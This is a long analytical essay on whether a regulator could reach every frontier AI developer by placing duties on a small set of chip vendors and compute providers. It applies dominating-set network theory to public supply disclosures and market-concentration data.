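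In most of these networks, choosing nodes in order of degree worked almost as well as the greedy algorithm. Papachristou points out that this should not happen in general, because the best-connected nodes often share many of their neighbours. In these core–periphery networks, they apparently shared few. This fits the exception Molnár and colleagues made, in their work on degree rankings, for networks whose hubs link mainly to poorly connected nodes.

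Other ways of finding a core did much worse. Papachristou compared the model with two others. In Jia and Benson's model, each node has a "coreness" score, and the chance of a link depends on the sum of the two nodes' scores. In Tudisco and Higham's, the chance depends on the higher-ranked node of the pair. On the political blogs, Papachristou's ranking needed six nodes to reach 80 per cent, Jia and Benson's about 75, and Tudisco and Higham's about 236. A regulator who asked a network scientist for "the core" could therefore get any of these three answers, depending on the model used.

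The counts also depend on several choices that would matter a great deal to a regulator, the first being the 80 per cent target. In the invented network, A and C would meet this target with 86 per cent coverage but leave developer 7 with no regulated supplier. If the purpose is to reach every frontier developer, the last 20 per cent matters most, because the developers that the large suppliers miss are likely to have unusual arrangements.

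Papachristou also removed every node with four or fewer links from all networks except the Underground network, treating these nodes as outliers or as not engaged with the rest. Nodes with few links are the hardest to dominate. The same filter would delete the whole invented network, since even supplier A has only four customers.

In the three academic hiring networks, the top node is an entry called "All others", which combines every institution outside the United States. Because it stands for hundreds of institutions, it has links to almost every other node, which is probably a large part of why these networks have such small dominating sets. A map of AI suppliers that merged many companies into one entry could have a very small dominating set for the same reason.

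Papachristou also ignored the direction and size of links, so a country counts as reaching another whether it buys from it or sells to it, and regardless of how much. In the fitted trade network, Finland is alone at the top, Hungary, Slovenia, Singapore and Chile are on the next level, and Germany is one level below them. Few people would use this ranking to decide whose metal exports matter most, though it may be a fair ranking of countries by number of recorded partners.

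### Networks with hubs that still need many nodes

Many networks have a few nodes with very many links and many nodes with very few. In a scale-free network the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^(−γ), and a smaller γ means larger hubs. Most real examples have a γ between 2 and 3. One might expect a handful of hubs to be able to dominate any such network.

In *Minimum Dominating Sets in Scale-Free Network Ensembles*, Molnár, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2013) tested this on artificial networks. They used three construction methods to build hundreds of networks for each combination of size and γ, keeping the average number of links per node fixed. They then estimated each network's minimum dominating set with the greedy algorithm.

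When no node in a network of N nodes could have more than √N links, the dominating set grew in proportion to N under all three methods, whatever the value of γ. Without that limit, two of the methods produced a sharp change at a γ of about 1.9. The set still grew in proportion to N above that value but hardly grew below it, because the one, two or three largest hubs had links to a sizeable share of all nodes. Most real networks do not have a γ this low.

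The third construction method, the configuration model, gave proportional growth for every γ. Molnár and colleagues think this is because the method joins loose link ends at random, and the largest hubs have so many ends that they often join to one another several times. After the duplicates are merged, the hubs have used many of their link ends on one another. Nodes with few links are left to connect with each other, and the dominating set has to include many of them. When the number of links is fixed, a denser core can therefore make a network harder to dominate.

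They also report that Cooper and colleagues had found proportional growth in another well-known model, in which new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many links. Nacher and Akutsu had earlier concluded that networks with larger hubs are easy to dominate, but used only one construction method. Sets that dominated only a fixed fraction of the nodes grew in the same way as sets that dominated all of them.

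These results differ from Papachristou's theorem because the two describe different kinds of growth. In Papachristou's model, the average number of links rises as the network grows, and the top node links to a constant share of the others. Molnár and colleagues held the average fixed. Frontier developers are probably closer to the second case, since a developer does not take on more suppliers merely because the industry has more companies. But the regulator's network is small and is not growing without limit, so even a cover that grew in proportion to it could still be a short list.

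Molnár and colleagues also derive a lower bound that a regulator could use. In the best possible case, no two hubs share a neighbour, so a hub with k links dominates k + 1 nodes, counting itself. The lower bound is the number of hubs needed, starting with the largest, for these totals to add up to the size of the network. A regulator would count only customers. In the invented network, A has four frontier customers and B has three, which makes seven, so any cover needs at least two members. The true minimum is three, because A and B have two customers in common. A regulator would therefore need the customer lists, not just the counts, to confirm that a small cover exists.

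### Mapping the AI industry from public documents

None of these networks contains an AI company. The best available map of the industry comes from Cen and colleagues, whose rankings of central organisations appeared in the first section. They started with 36 providers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba, and searched Google for each one alongside words such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition", for every month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to process each page twice and label each relationship's type and direction.

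Merging different names for the same organisation and dropping actors that appeared in fewer than three records left 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. In a check of 50 random records against their sources, 45 were right in every field examined. One wrongly listed a completed investment as proposed, and the reviewers could not verify the other four.

Each link stands for one type of relationship between two actors in one month, so a long-running relationship counts many times. Microsoft and OpenAI had an investment relationship in 48 separate months, a partnership in 47 and a supply relationship in 39, for a total of at least 134 links between a single pair. Before the final filter, the dataset contained only 20,228 distinct pairs.

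The links also don't record the size of a deal. A contract for a few hundred chips and one for several hundred thousand would each count once in any month when someone reported them. The links therefore depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. About 38 per cent of the underlying records come from Yahoo Finance and TechCrunch, and four-fifths of the monthly links are each based on a single document.

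### Whether AI suppliers form a core

Cen and colleagues measured how concentrated this network is but did not fit a core–periphery model to it. The AI compute and hardware part contains 740 companies, and the most connected tenth account for 85.5 per cent of its "relationship strength", a count of monthly links. This part was the most concentrated of the areas they compared. By another measure, its links are as concentrated as if about 18 companies shared them equally.

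This is good evidence of hubs but much weaker evidence of a core. The network would be just as concentrated if several large suppliers had separate customers and no dealings with one another. In a core, the hubs must also link densely to one another. Some clearly do. Anthropic and Google had dealings in 44 of the 48 months, and Amazon and Nvidia in 32. But those are selected examples, and nobody has compared the density of links among the hubs with the density elsewhere.

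Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration has been rising since late 2023. The share held by the top tenth and the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, both support this. But their third measure, the equivalent number of equal companies, also rose, which by their own definition indicates a more even spread. The industry may be adding small companies on its fringe and large companies near the top at the same time.

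Nvidia, the largest hub in the data, falls well short of reaching everyone. It has a degree of 451 among the 657 actors with links about compute, about four times that of second-placed Google. This degree counts links in both directions, so Nvidia may have fewer than 451 distinct neighbours, and at least 205 of these actors have no recorded link to it. Most of the actors without a link are not frontier developers, and a regulator may not need to reach them.

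An algorithm that looks for densely linked groups of actors found several large communities, each with its own leading companies. OpenAI and Microsoft belong to one, Anthropic and Amazon to another, Google to a third and Nvidia to a fourth. About 55 per cent of links cross between communities, so the groups overlap a good deal. Ansari and Pawanesh note that a network can have both communities and a core, and a core may span several communities, so the result doesn't rule out a single core. But it suggests that a regulator should not expect one or two suppliers to have close ties with every developer.

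However, the communities don't show who supplies whom. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei are in the same community as the United States government, more likely because of American export controls than American supplies.

Cen and colleagues address the regulator's question more directly with SpringRank, a ranking that uses the direction of links to place suppliers above the actors they supply. In the ranking based on relationships where one actor provides something to another, the chip manufacturer TSMC is highest, followed by the chip company Groq, the compute providers Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN, and the chip designer Broadcom. Google and Microsoft have the most links of this type but are not in the top six.

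A high SpringRank means that a company supplies others much more than others supply it, but the company may still have few customers, or no frontier developers among them. Crusoe, for example, ranks third, though its weighted degree is 62, compared with 158 for TSMC. TSMC sells mainly to chip designers, so a duty on TSMC would usually reach a developer only through another supplier. A regulator that chose from the top of this ranking would select companies far upstream, whose customers might not together form a cover.

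The dataset would be more useful for listing each supplier's customers than for showing a core. Anyone can download it, select the links in which a company provides compute to a frontier developer, and solve the covering problem from the previous section. Cen and colleagues started by searching for developers by name, so the map should be most complete around the nodes that a regulator wants to cover. It will be less complete for Chinese developers because the team searched in English and from San Francisco.

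The filtered network could leave out a specialist provider with one customer and little press coverage, like supplier E. Such a company might appear in only one document, and two readings of that document would usually give two records, while the filter requires at least three. The public dataset keeps these companies. Merging names also removes some supply links. Google's AI laboratory and its cloud business become one node, so the network no longer shows the compute that one provides to the other.

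The most serious problem is that the data record whether a relationship was in force when a document was published, not whether it still is. A contract that began in 2023 and lapsed without an announcement would remain in the network and could produce a false cover. Each record links to its source, so a regulator could check the contracts on which a proposed cover depends. But there are few frontier developers, so a regulator with the power to demand answers would do better to ask each of them where it gets its compute.

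## Which suppliers would cover today's frontier developers

Nobody has published customer lists for the whole AI industry, but several developers disclosed much about their suppliers in 2026, partly because Anthropic and SpaceX filed to go public. These disclosures allow a first test of two of the rule's premises: that every frontier developer depends on an outside supplier, and that a few identifiable suppliers serve them all.

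The test includes twelve developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX), Microsoft, Amazon, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance. The December 2026 search for supply deals was thorough only for OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. It included links to the other five Western developers where they came up in passing, and it did not extend to the four Chinese ones. The covers below are calculated from the public deals found, so they surely miss some real contracts.

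### OpenAI and Anthropic buy from many suppliers

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's published list of companies that process its business customers' data included six under cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the chip company Cerebras. Seven weeks later, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) described OpenAI's suppliers and included Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, AWS and Cerebras, along with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, but not Google. Google's link to OpenAI is therefore uncertain, as the contract may have ended or may have been too small to mention.

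A list of companies that handle customer data mostly shows where finished models run, and training may happen elsewhere. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas, on Nvidia chips in Oracle's cloud. OpenAI also bought capacity from Cerebras, but to make its models answer faster rather than to train them (OpenAI, 2026). The calculations below count any supply of compute as a link, so a regulator concerned only with training would have fewer links.

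Anthropic has even more suppliers. Its main cloud providers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it also rents from SpaceX, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, an account of the company's share prospectus. It uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software to assign work among them. Anthropic confirms that it both trains and runs its Claude models on the Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips. In August it added Volta, a cloud company launched about a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*.

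Some of Anthropic's contracts are hard to place in a supply network. Its large deal with the cloud company Akamai is for ordinary processors (CPUs), according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*. Akamai does not count, because compute here means processing on AI chips. Two other contracts, with the providers Lambda and Nscale, may never deliver anything. Patience noted in November that Lambda had missed a deadline and Anthropic may cancel that contract. Patience also noted that much of the Nscale contract depends on financing that nobody has found yet.

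It can also be unclear who the supplier is. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, with Broadcom guaranteeing most of its debt. Forkast reports that a second, similar deal is at a preliminary stage. The vehicle legally owns the chips, but requiring it to monitor their use would probably achieve little, because it exists only to hold them. Google designed the chips, and Broadcom carries much of the financial risk. A regulator would have to decide which of the three to treat as the supplier. The calculations below treat Google as the supplier.

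Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to set up its own data centres, raises a similar question. Forlini explains that outside partners will find the sites, secure the power and manage the buildings, and that Anthropic will lease the compute from them. This is not self-supply as defined here, because Anthropic's corporate group does not own the data centres. But a landlord may know much less than a cloud company would about what its tenant is running.

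### Developers with data centres of their own

Other developers depend less on outside providers. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), xAI was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, one of SpaceX's own data centres, while Anthropic rented capacity there and at the older Colossus site. Forlini reports that the rented capacity consists of Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. SpaceX is therefore both a supplier to Anthropic and the parent company of xAI, an Anthropic competitor.

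Mistral has a similar double role on a smaller scale. NVIDIA reports that Mistral's first deployment runs 18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems, and w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* mentions an existing 40-megawatt training site at Bruyères-le-Châtel in France. Mistral also offers other companies capacity that it builds and operates, according to its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). One of these companies, Microsoft, will use Mistral's European data centres for AI development and for its own cloud services, Hürriyet Daily News reported in July in *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*. The companies did not disclose how much compute the deal involves.

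Mistral has also bought from Google. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, found that in February 2025 Mistral was handling personal data on Google's cloud and had just extended this from Ireland to the United States. It is unclear whether Mistral still does so. Mistral had also stopped promising to notify customers of every change to its list of data processors. It now promises notice only when it adds or replaces one, so customers might not hear that an existing supplier had taken on a larger role.

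The only evidence for Meta is press reports. Some from 2025 describe a long cloud contract with Google, and SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions reports of a deal with Cerebras.

The table shows these links as of late 2026. A question mark means the link is old, conditional, contradicted by another document or known only from press reports. A contract may still exist where the entry is "None found".

| Developer | Chip designs used | Outside compute providers | Own data centres | Sources, first-hand where possible |
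|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras; its own, made with Broadcom | Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave, Cerebras; Google (?) | Some, developed with partners | OpenAI, July 2026; Friar, August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Volta; Lambda (?), Nscale (?); one lessor undisclosed | Leased from partners | Forlini, on the prospectus of October 2026; Anthropic; Stanciuc for Volta; Cape Fear Advisors for CoreWeave |
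| Google | Its own; others not checked | None found | Yes | Not checked |
| Amazon | Its own; Nvidia chips in its cloud | None found | Yes | Own use not checked |
| xAI | Nvidia | None found | Yes | Willison, quoting SpaceX, May 2026; Forlini |
| Microsoft | Not checked | Mistral (amount undisclosed); Nebius (?) | Yes | Hürriyet Daily News, quoting both companies, July 2026 |
| Mistral | Nvidia | Google (?) | Yes | NVIDIA; Mistral AI, August 2026; Schneider, for Google in 2025 |
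| Meta | Cerebras (?); others not checked | Google (?) | Yes | No first-hand source found |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### Nvidia as a cover on its own

Suppose first that the regulator can choose only among chip vendors, and that a vendor covers every developer that uses its chips, including developers that rent them through a cloud. Leaving out the uncertain links, four developers have a known outside vendor:

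- OpenAI uses chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras.
- Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.
- xAI uses chips from Nvidia.
- Mistral uses chips from Nvidia.

Nvidia alone covers all four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral). No other single vendor does, because xAI and Mistral have only Nvidia on record. AMD covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. If xAI and Mistral turned out to use AMD chips as well, AMD would be an equally good choice.

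Nvidia probably supplies Microsoft and Meta too. Meta trained its earlier Llama models on Nvidia chips, and the part of Mistral's capacity that Microsoft rents may well consist of them. But if a regulator fed the table into a solver as it stands, question marks included, the solver would select Cerebras for regulation because it is the only vendor listed for Meta. A gap in the data can make a minor supplier look indispensable, and the solver's output would not distinguish Cerebras from a supplier whose customer really had no alternative.

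Google and Amazon are different because they design their own AI chips. Amazon also has many Nvidia chips, and OpenAI alone uses hundreds of thousands of them through AWS. If Amazon doesn't use them for its own models, a duty on Nvidia would reach Amazon's customers but not Amazon's own AI development. A regulator might miss this, because an ordinary map of the industry would still show Nvidia supplying Amazon.

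### Covers made of compute providers

If the regulator can choose only among compute providers, the table gives certain outside links for three developers:

- OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and Cerebras.
- Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Volta.
- Microsoft rents from Mistral.

Mistral has to be chosen because of Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic share three providers, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, so adding any one of them completes the cover. The minimum is therefore two suppliers, and three pairs achieve it. If Google still supplies OpenAI, it could also complete the cover, which would make four pairs.

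Mistral's place in every one of these covers is hard to take seriously, because it depends on treating all links alike, however little compute they carry. Microsoft runs one of the world's largest clouds and only rents some extra capacity in Europe from Mistral, a much smaller company. Even with all links treated alike, Mistral would no longer be essential if press reports of a contract between Microsoft and Nebius, a specialist provider, are correct, since Nebius could take its place.

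Of the other five Western developers, Google, Amazon and xAI have no outside compute provider on record, and Mistral and Meta have only uncertain ones. No set of outside providers can therefore cover all eight developers. As far as public deals show, the premise that every developer depends on an outside supplier is false for compute. It is closer to true for chips, where only Google and possibly Amazon don't depend on one.

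### Counting self-supply

If in-house compute counts as provision, as Heim and colleagues proposed, Google is a compute provider to its own AI laboratory, so the regulator can choose it. The table compares the results with and without in-house compute, using only the certain links. The comparison is based on the assumptions that Google's own models run only on Google's chips and that Meta runs at least some of its AI work in its own data centres.

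| Candidates | If self-supply does not count | If self-supply counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip vendors (six developers with known chips) | Nvidia covers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. Google has no possible supplier, and Amazon's case is unclear. | Nvidia, Google and Amazon cover all six. |
| Compute providers (eight Western developers) | Two suppliers cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The other five have no certain supplier. | Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Mistral and Meta cover all eight. |

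Google is the hardest case because it designs its own chips and runs its own cloud. If self-supply doesn't count, the regulator can't reach Google through any chip vendor or cloud provider. If it does count, both the vendor cover and the provider cover must include Google. The provider cover must also include Amazon, but whether the vendor cover must do so depends on missing information about which chips Amazon's models run on. Nvidia and Google are enough if those models run on Nvidia chips, but the regulator also needs Amazon if they run only on Amazon's own. A regulator without that information would have to choose all three vendors to be sure of covering Amazon.

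Regulators may be able to reach Google's chips through another company. Companies that design their own AI chips often have a partner that helps turn the design into a product. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design its own accelerators and that Broadcom would help develop and deploy them. Broadcom has long had a similar role in Google's chips. If such a partner counts as a vendor, Nvidia and Broadcom would together cover OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google without relying on self-supply. This depends on what regulators could require Broadcom to do. Broadcom would know roughly how many chips it had delivered to Google, but it has no obvious way to see what Google does with them.

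xAI and Mistral run their own data centres on bought chips. A regulator can therefore reach them from outside through Nvidia, but not through any provider known for certain to serve them. For developers like these, the choice between regulating vendors and regulating providers matters more than the choice of any particular company. With vendors, self-supply makes no difference to them. With providers, they are out of reach unless self-supply counts, and then each forces the choice of its own group.

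Only one set of five providers covers all eight developers. No two of Google, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Meta share a supplier known with certainty, so each needs a separate member of the set. The same five providers also cover the other three developers, because Amazon supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mistral supplies Microsoft. Oracle, CoreWeave and Volta, which sell compute but don't train frontier models of their own, are not needed.

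As a result, every company in the cover belongs to the same group as a frontier developer. The regulator would supervise five of the eight developers' groups directly and reach only three through another company. Regulating all eight directly would mean only three more companies. The rule also loses some of its appeal, which lies partly in having a supplier check on its customer. Google's cloud business can report a suspiciously large job by Anthropic with some independence. When it reports on Google's own laboratory, the company is reporting on itself, and a regulator might as well put the duty on the laboratory.

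Chip vendors look better by this measure. If Nvidia supplies Microsoft and Meta, then Nvidia, Google and Amazon cover all eight Western developers, and six of those developers have a regulated supplier outside their own corporate group. But this set is smaller partly because it uses a weaker standard of coverage, since vendors have little control over chips they have delivered.

### Developers whose suppliers are unknown

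The search was limited, so the missing information about DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance is not evidence that they keep their suppliers secret. But if a developer did keep its suppliers secret, a regulator could not write that developer's constraint, because it would not know which suppliers to include.

The regulator could still work out a range for the answer. If self-supply counts, each of the four Chinese developers has at least one supplier the regulator could choose. Covering all twelve developers takes at least five providers, because the eight Western ones alone require five. The regulator would then need to add at most one provider for each Chinese developer, so the minimum for all twelve is between five and nine. It would be nine if each Chinese developer had only one supplier, and that supplier served none of the other eleven. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so the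 regulator would probably have to include it, as it does Google, but if Moonshot rented from Alibaba, that one addition would cover both. For chip vendors, the answer depends largely on how far the Chinese developers use Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's.

The regulator can use these limits to estimate how many companies it may need, but not to identify them. It cannot claim to have a cover until it knows at least one supplier of every developer, though it does not need to know all of them. For example, one confirmed contract between Moonshot and a company already in the set would be enough to show that Moonshot is covered.

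Company filings provide some of this information, but they leave gaps even for Anthropic, whose suppliers are probably better documented than any other developer's. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. They counted eighteen relationships, some of them investments or leases. Both sides named the other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Anthropic alone named its partner in eight, the partner alone named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two. One of those two is CoreWeave's supply deal, which CoreWeave announced in press releases and an investor presentation but which appears in neither company's filings.

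Suppliers tended to name Anthropic when the deal was large compared with their own revenue. A year of the contract equals at least 39 per cent of revenue for Nscale, SpaceX, Akamai and Broadcom, and all four named Anthropic in a filing. The figure is about 4 per cent for Alphabet, Google's parent, and about 2 per cent for Microsoft, and neither named it. Alphabet referred only to "a private company". Amazon was the exception and named Anthropic, though its figure is only 1.5 per cent. The comparison covers only seven suppliers, but the pattern makes sense, since companies have to tell investors what matters to their finances. This is a problem for a regulator, because the largest suppliers are the most likely to serve several developers, and so to belong to a small cover, but have the least reason to identify any one customer.

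Confidentiality clauses also conceal many relationships, as Cen (2025) reported in *AI Supply Chains*, a talk about an early version of the industry map that Cen and colleagues later published. Companies describe the same relationship differently in press releases and in filings. Privately held developers have less to disclose. Until Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, outsiders would have had to assemble most of its row in the table from announcements and news reports.

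### How one link changes the answer

The effect of a mistake depends on which link is wrong. The next table starts from the cover of five compute providers, counting self-supply, and changes one entry at a time.

| Change to the data | Smallest cover | Members |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Mistral, Meta |
| Add Google as a supplier to OpenAI | 5 | The same |
| Remove SpaceX as a supplier to Anthropic | 5 | The same |
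| Add Google as a supplier to Mistral | 5 | Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Meta, and either Microsoft or Mistral |
| Add Google as a supplier to Meta | 4 | Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Mistral |
| Remove Mistral as a supplier to Microsoft | 6 | The original five and Microsoft |
| Count only Oracle as a supplier to OpenAI | 6 | The original five and Oracle |

Google's disputed link to OpenAI does not affect which suppliers are chosen, since Amazon already covers OpenAI. SpaceX's link to Anthropic does not affect the choice either. Either side can end that arrangement on 90 days' notice, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that, given the notice periods, both of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX could end by the end of May 2027. Amazon and Google would still cover Anthropic, and SpaceX would still be needed to cover xAI.

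The link from Google to Mistral changes which suppliers can be in the minimum cover, but not how many it needs. Without the link, Mistral is its own only supplier, so every minimum cover includes it. With the link, Google covers Mistral, and the last supplier in the set only has to cover Microsoft, which either Microsoft or Mistral can do. If the regulator chose Mistral, the company could fairly ask why it had been chosen over a far larger one. It would have grounds for that complaint only if it still uses a Google cloud service that it was using in February 2025.

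The size of the set depends most on Google's reported contract with Meta. If the contract is in force, the regulator can leave out Meta's own data centres and needs only four companies in the set. A regulator that could not confirm the contract would do better to include Meta, since regulating one unnecessary company is a smaller mistake than leaving a developer uncovered.

The last row shows what happens if the regulator demands stronger evidence about training. Oracle is the provider that OpenAI has publicly tied to the training of a particular model. If only that link counted for OpenAI, and other developers' links stayed the same, Amazon would no longer cover OpenAI and the regulator would have to add Oracle.

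Deciding who counts as a frontier developer can change the result in the same way. Mistral's models may not be close enough to the highest capability of the time to qualify. Without Mistral as a developer, the minimum is still five suppliers, but again the fifth can be either Microsoft or Mistral, because Mistral would still be listed as a supplier.

Developers with many suppliers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rarely affect which suppliers need regulating, because if one contract is missing or mistaken, the regulator can still reach them through several others. Anthropic's 318-page prospectus therefore hardly matters to the calculation. The result depends mainly on developers with only one or two known suppliers, which in late 2026 also have the poorest public records. For example, a single press report about Meta changes the number of companies to regulate. A regulator with limited time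 should start by asking Meta, Microsoft and Mistral who supplies them.

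## What changes when supply runs one way

Mistral and Microsoft have a contract for compute, and a regulator needs to know which of them is the supplier. A supplier can see how much its customer buys and can refuse to provide more. The customer usually can't see as much of its supplier's own AI work. The rule's third premise, that a duty on a supplier affects the developer downstream, therefore depends on the direction of each link. It also depends on how many other companies are between the supplier and the developer.

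### Following links in one direction

In a directed graph, every link points from one node to another. A set of nodes is a directed dominating set if every node outside the set has an incoming link from a node in the set. Any node without an incoming link must therefore be in the set. Alizadeh, Pósfai and Ghasemi (2022), in *Controllability of complex networks*, use directed dominating sets to look for a few nodes from which an operator could steer a whole network.

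In the invented network, each link points from a supplier (A to E) to a developer (1 to 7). No link points to a supplier, so a directed dominating set of the whole network must contain all five suppliers. If the set only has to reach the developers, the answer is again the minimum cover of A, E and either C or D.

A solver that ignored direction could return {A, 5, 6, 7}, one of the eight minimum dominating sets of the undirected graph. Supplier A is a neighbour of developers 1 to 4, developer 5 is a neighbour of B, C and D, and developer 7 is a neighbour of E. A regulator that used this set would oversee one supplier and three developers. It would reach all seven developers, but three of them by the direct supervision that the rule is meant to avoid. If it oversaw only supplier A, it would reach four developers.

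Ignoring the direction of supply gives an even stranger result for the companies in the previous section. If we use the links known with certainty among the eight Western developers and count self-supply, removing the directions makes Anthropic a neighbour of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which supply it. Microsoft also becomes a neighbour of OpenAI and Mistral. The smallest dominating set then shrinks from five companies to three: Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The regulator would rely on Anthropic to keep watch on Google's AI laboratory and on xAI only because Anthropic rents compute from their parent companies.

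Data on the AI industry also mix supply with other relationships. Partnerships have no direction, and the direction of an investment doesn't show which company supplies the other. A shareholder also doesn't normally learn how many chips a company used last month. Some records list a company's customers and others list its suppliers, so anyone who combines them has to reverse the links from one type. A regulator could use the labels in Cen and colleagues' map to keep only the supply links.

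### Reaching developers through several companies

Suppliers have suppliers of their own, so a regulator might reach more developers by placing duties further up the chain. Alizadeh and colleagues handle longer chains with an accessibility graph. It has the same nodes as the original network, and it links one node to another whenever the original has a directed path of at most k links from the first to the second. A set dominates the original network within k steps if it is a directed dominating set of the accessibility graph.

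Suppose that in the invented network, factory P makes the chips for suppliers A to D, and factory Q makes those for E. A single equipment maker, M, sells machines to both factories. P reaches developer 1 in two steps, through A, and M reaches developer 1 in three.

| Steps allowed | Smallest set reaching all seven developers | Number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, E and either C or D | 3 |
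| 2 | P and either Q or E | 2 |
| 3 | M | 1 |

The two factories together reach every developer, and so does the equipment maker alone. Allowing more steps never makes the smallest set larger, because every set that worked before still works. A regulator that minimised the number of companies without limiting steps would therefore tend to choose the company furthest from the developers. The regulator has to set the limit before it runs the calculation, for reasons other than the number of companies. It can also break ties in favour of the nearer company, which here means choosing E over Q.

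Alizadeh and colleagues limited the number of steps because earlier work had found, in a mathematical model, that steering a network through long chains takes control signals with much more energy. Their seven-node example needs two input nodes if the longest chain can have four links, but three if it can have only two. In many of the real networks they studied, shorter chains needed few or no extra input nodes, only different ones. Their problem has a second condition that the regulator's lacks, so their counts don't apply to suppliers, but the same comparison is still worth making. In the invented network, the regulator has to regulate one more company for each step closer to the developers.

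Longer paths also introduce a new kind of error, because the chips supplied under one contract may not be the ones used in the next. Nvidia supplies Amazon and Amazon supplies Anthropic, so an accessibility graph would show Nvidia reaching Anthropic through Amazon. But Amazon also rents out chips of its own design, and a contract that used only those would not involve Nvidia. A regulator could avoid this error by splitting Amazon into separate nodes, one for each kind of chip it offers.

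### How far the real supply chain narrows

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to assess mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal companies score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

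| Layer | What it provides | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Rented computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | Tools for laying out chips | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Fast memory beside the processor | About 57% for one company | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Joining processor and memory into one AI chip | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
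| Leading-edge lithography | Machines that print the circuits | 100% for ASML | 10,000 | 1 |

Of these figures, the one for lithography is the most reliable, because ASML is the only maker and no estimate of market shares is needed. The packaging figure comes from an estimate by TrendForce, a market research company, that TSMC has 90 per cent of the market. Squaring 90 gives 8,100, and the remaining 10 per cent could add at most another 100.

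The cloud figure is the weakest for this purpose. It comes from Synergy Research Group's revenue shares for general cloud infrastructure, and Akimitsu uses revenue as a stand-in for installed computing capacity. A cloud company could have a large share of revenue and few AI chips. The index also leaves out data centres that developers run for themselves, because these earn no cloud revenue.

Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips but reports that one company supplies about 86 per cent of them. That share alone adds 86², or 7,396, to the index for chip vendors, so the index must be at least that high. Most of the rise in concentration between cloud companies and packaging has therefore already occurred at the chip vendor. A regulator that went on to packaging or lithography would gain little further concentration and be further from the developers.

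A regulator also cannot infer the size of a cover from the index. If factory P in the invented network made 90 per cent of the chips and Q made 10 per cent, the index would be 8,200, the same as for about 1.2 companies of equal size. P alone would still not cover developer 7, so the index has the same weakness as a ranking by market share.

Further upstream, selecting suppliers by concentration picks out companies that have almost nothing to do with AI. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives gallium production a concentration score of 9,804. Gallium refiners could not tell a regulator anything useful about a training run. Akimitsu adds that many of the most concentrated layers are under foreign or state control, beyond the reach of competition authorities.

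Akimitsu also explains why a supplier far upstream has only crude influence over developers. When the price of an input rises, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 1 per cent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by about 1 per cent. A surcharge imposed this far upstream on developers that broke the rules would therefore have little effect. The supplier's only strong threat is to stop delivering, which can't target a single developer. If M refused to serve P to punish developer 1, it would also harm the other five developers that depend on P's chips.

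### What each kind of supplier knows

The table lists what companies at each layer learn through ordinary business and the duties they could carry out with that knowledge. The entries for factories and equipment makers are inferences from what these companies sell.

| Supplier | Steps to the developer | What it knows | Duties it could carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | 1 | Its customer, and how much compute the customer uses | Verify identity, keep records, report large jobs, suspend service |
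| Chip vendor | 1 if the developer buys directly, otherwise 2 or more | The buyer, and the type and number of chips sold | Check buyers, report large sales, refuse future orders |
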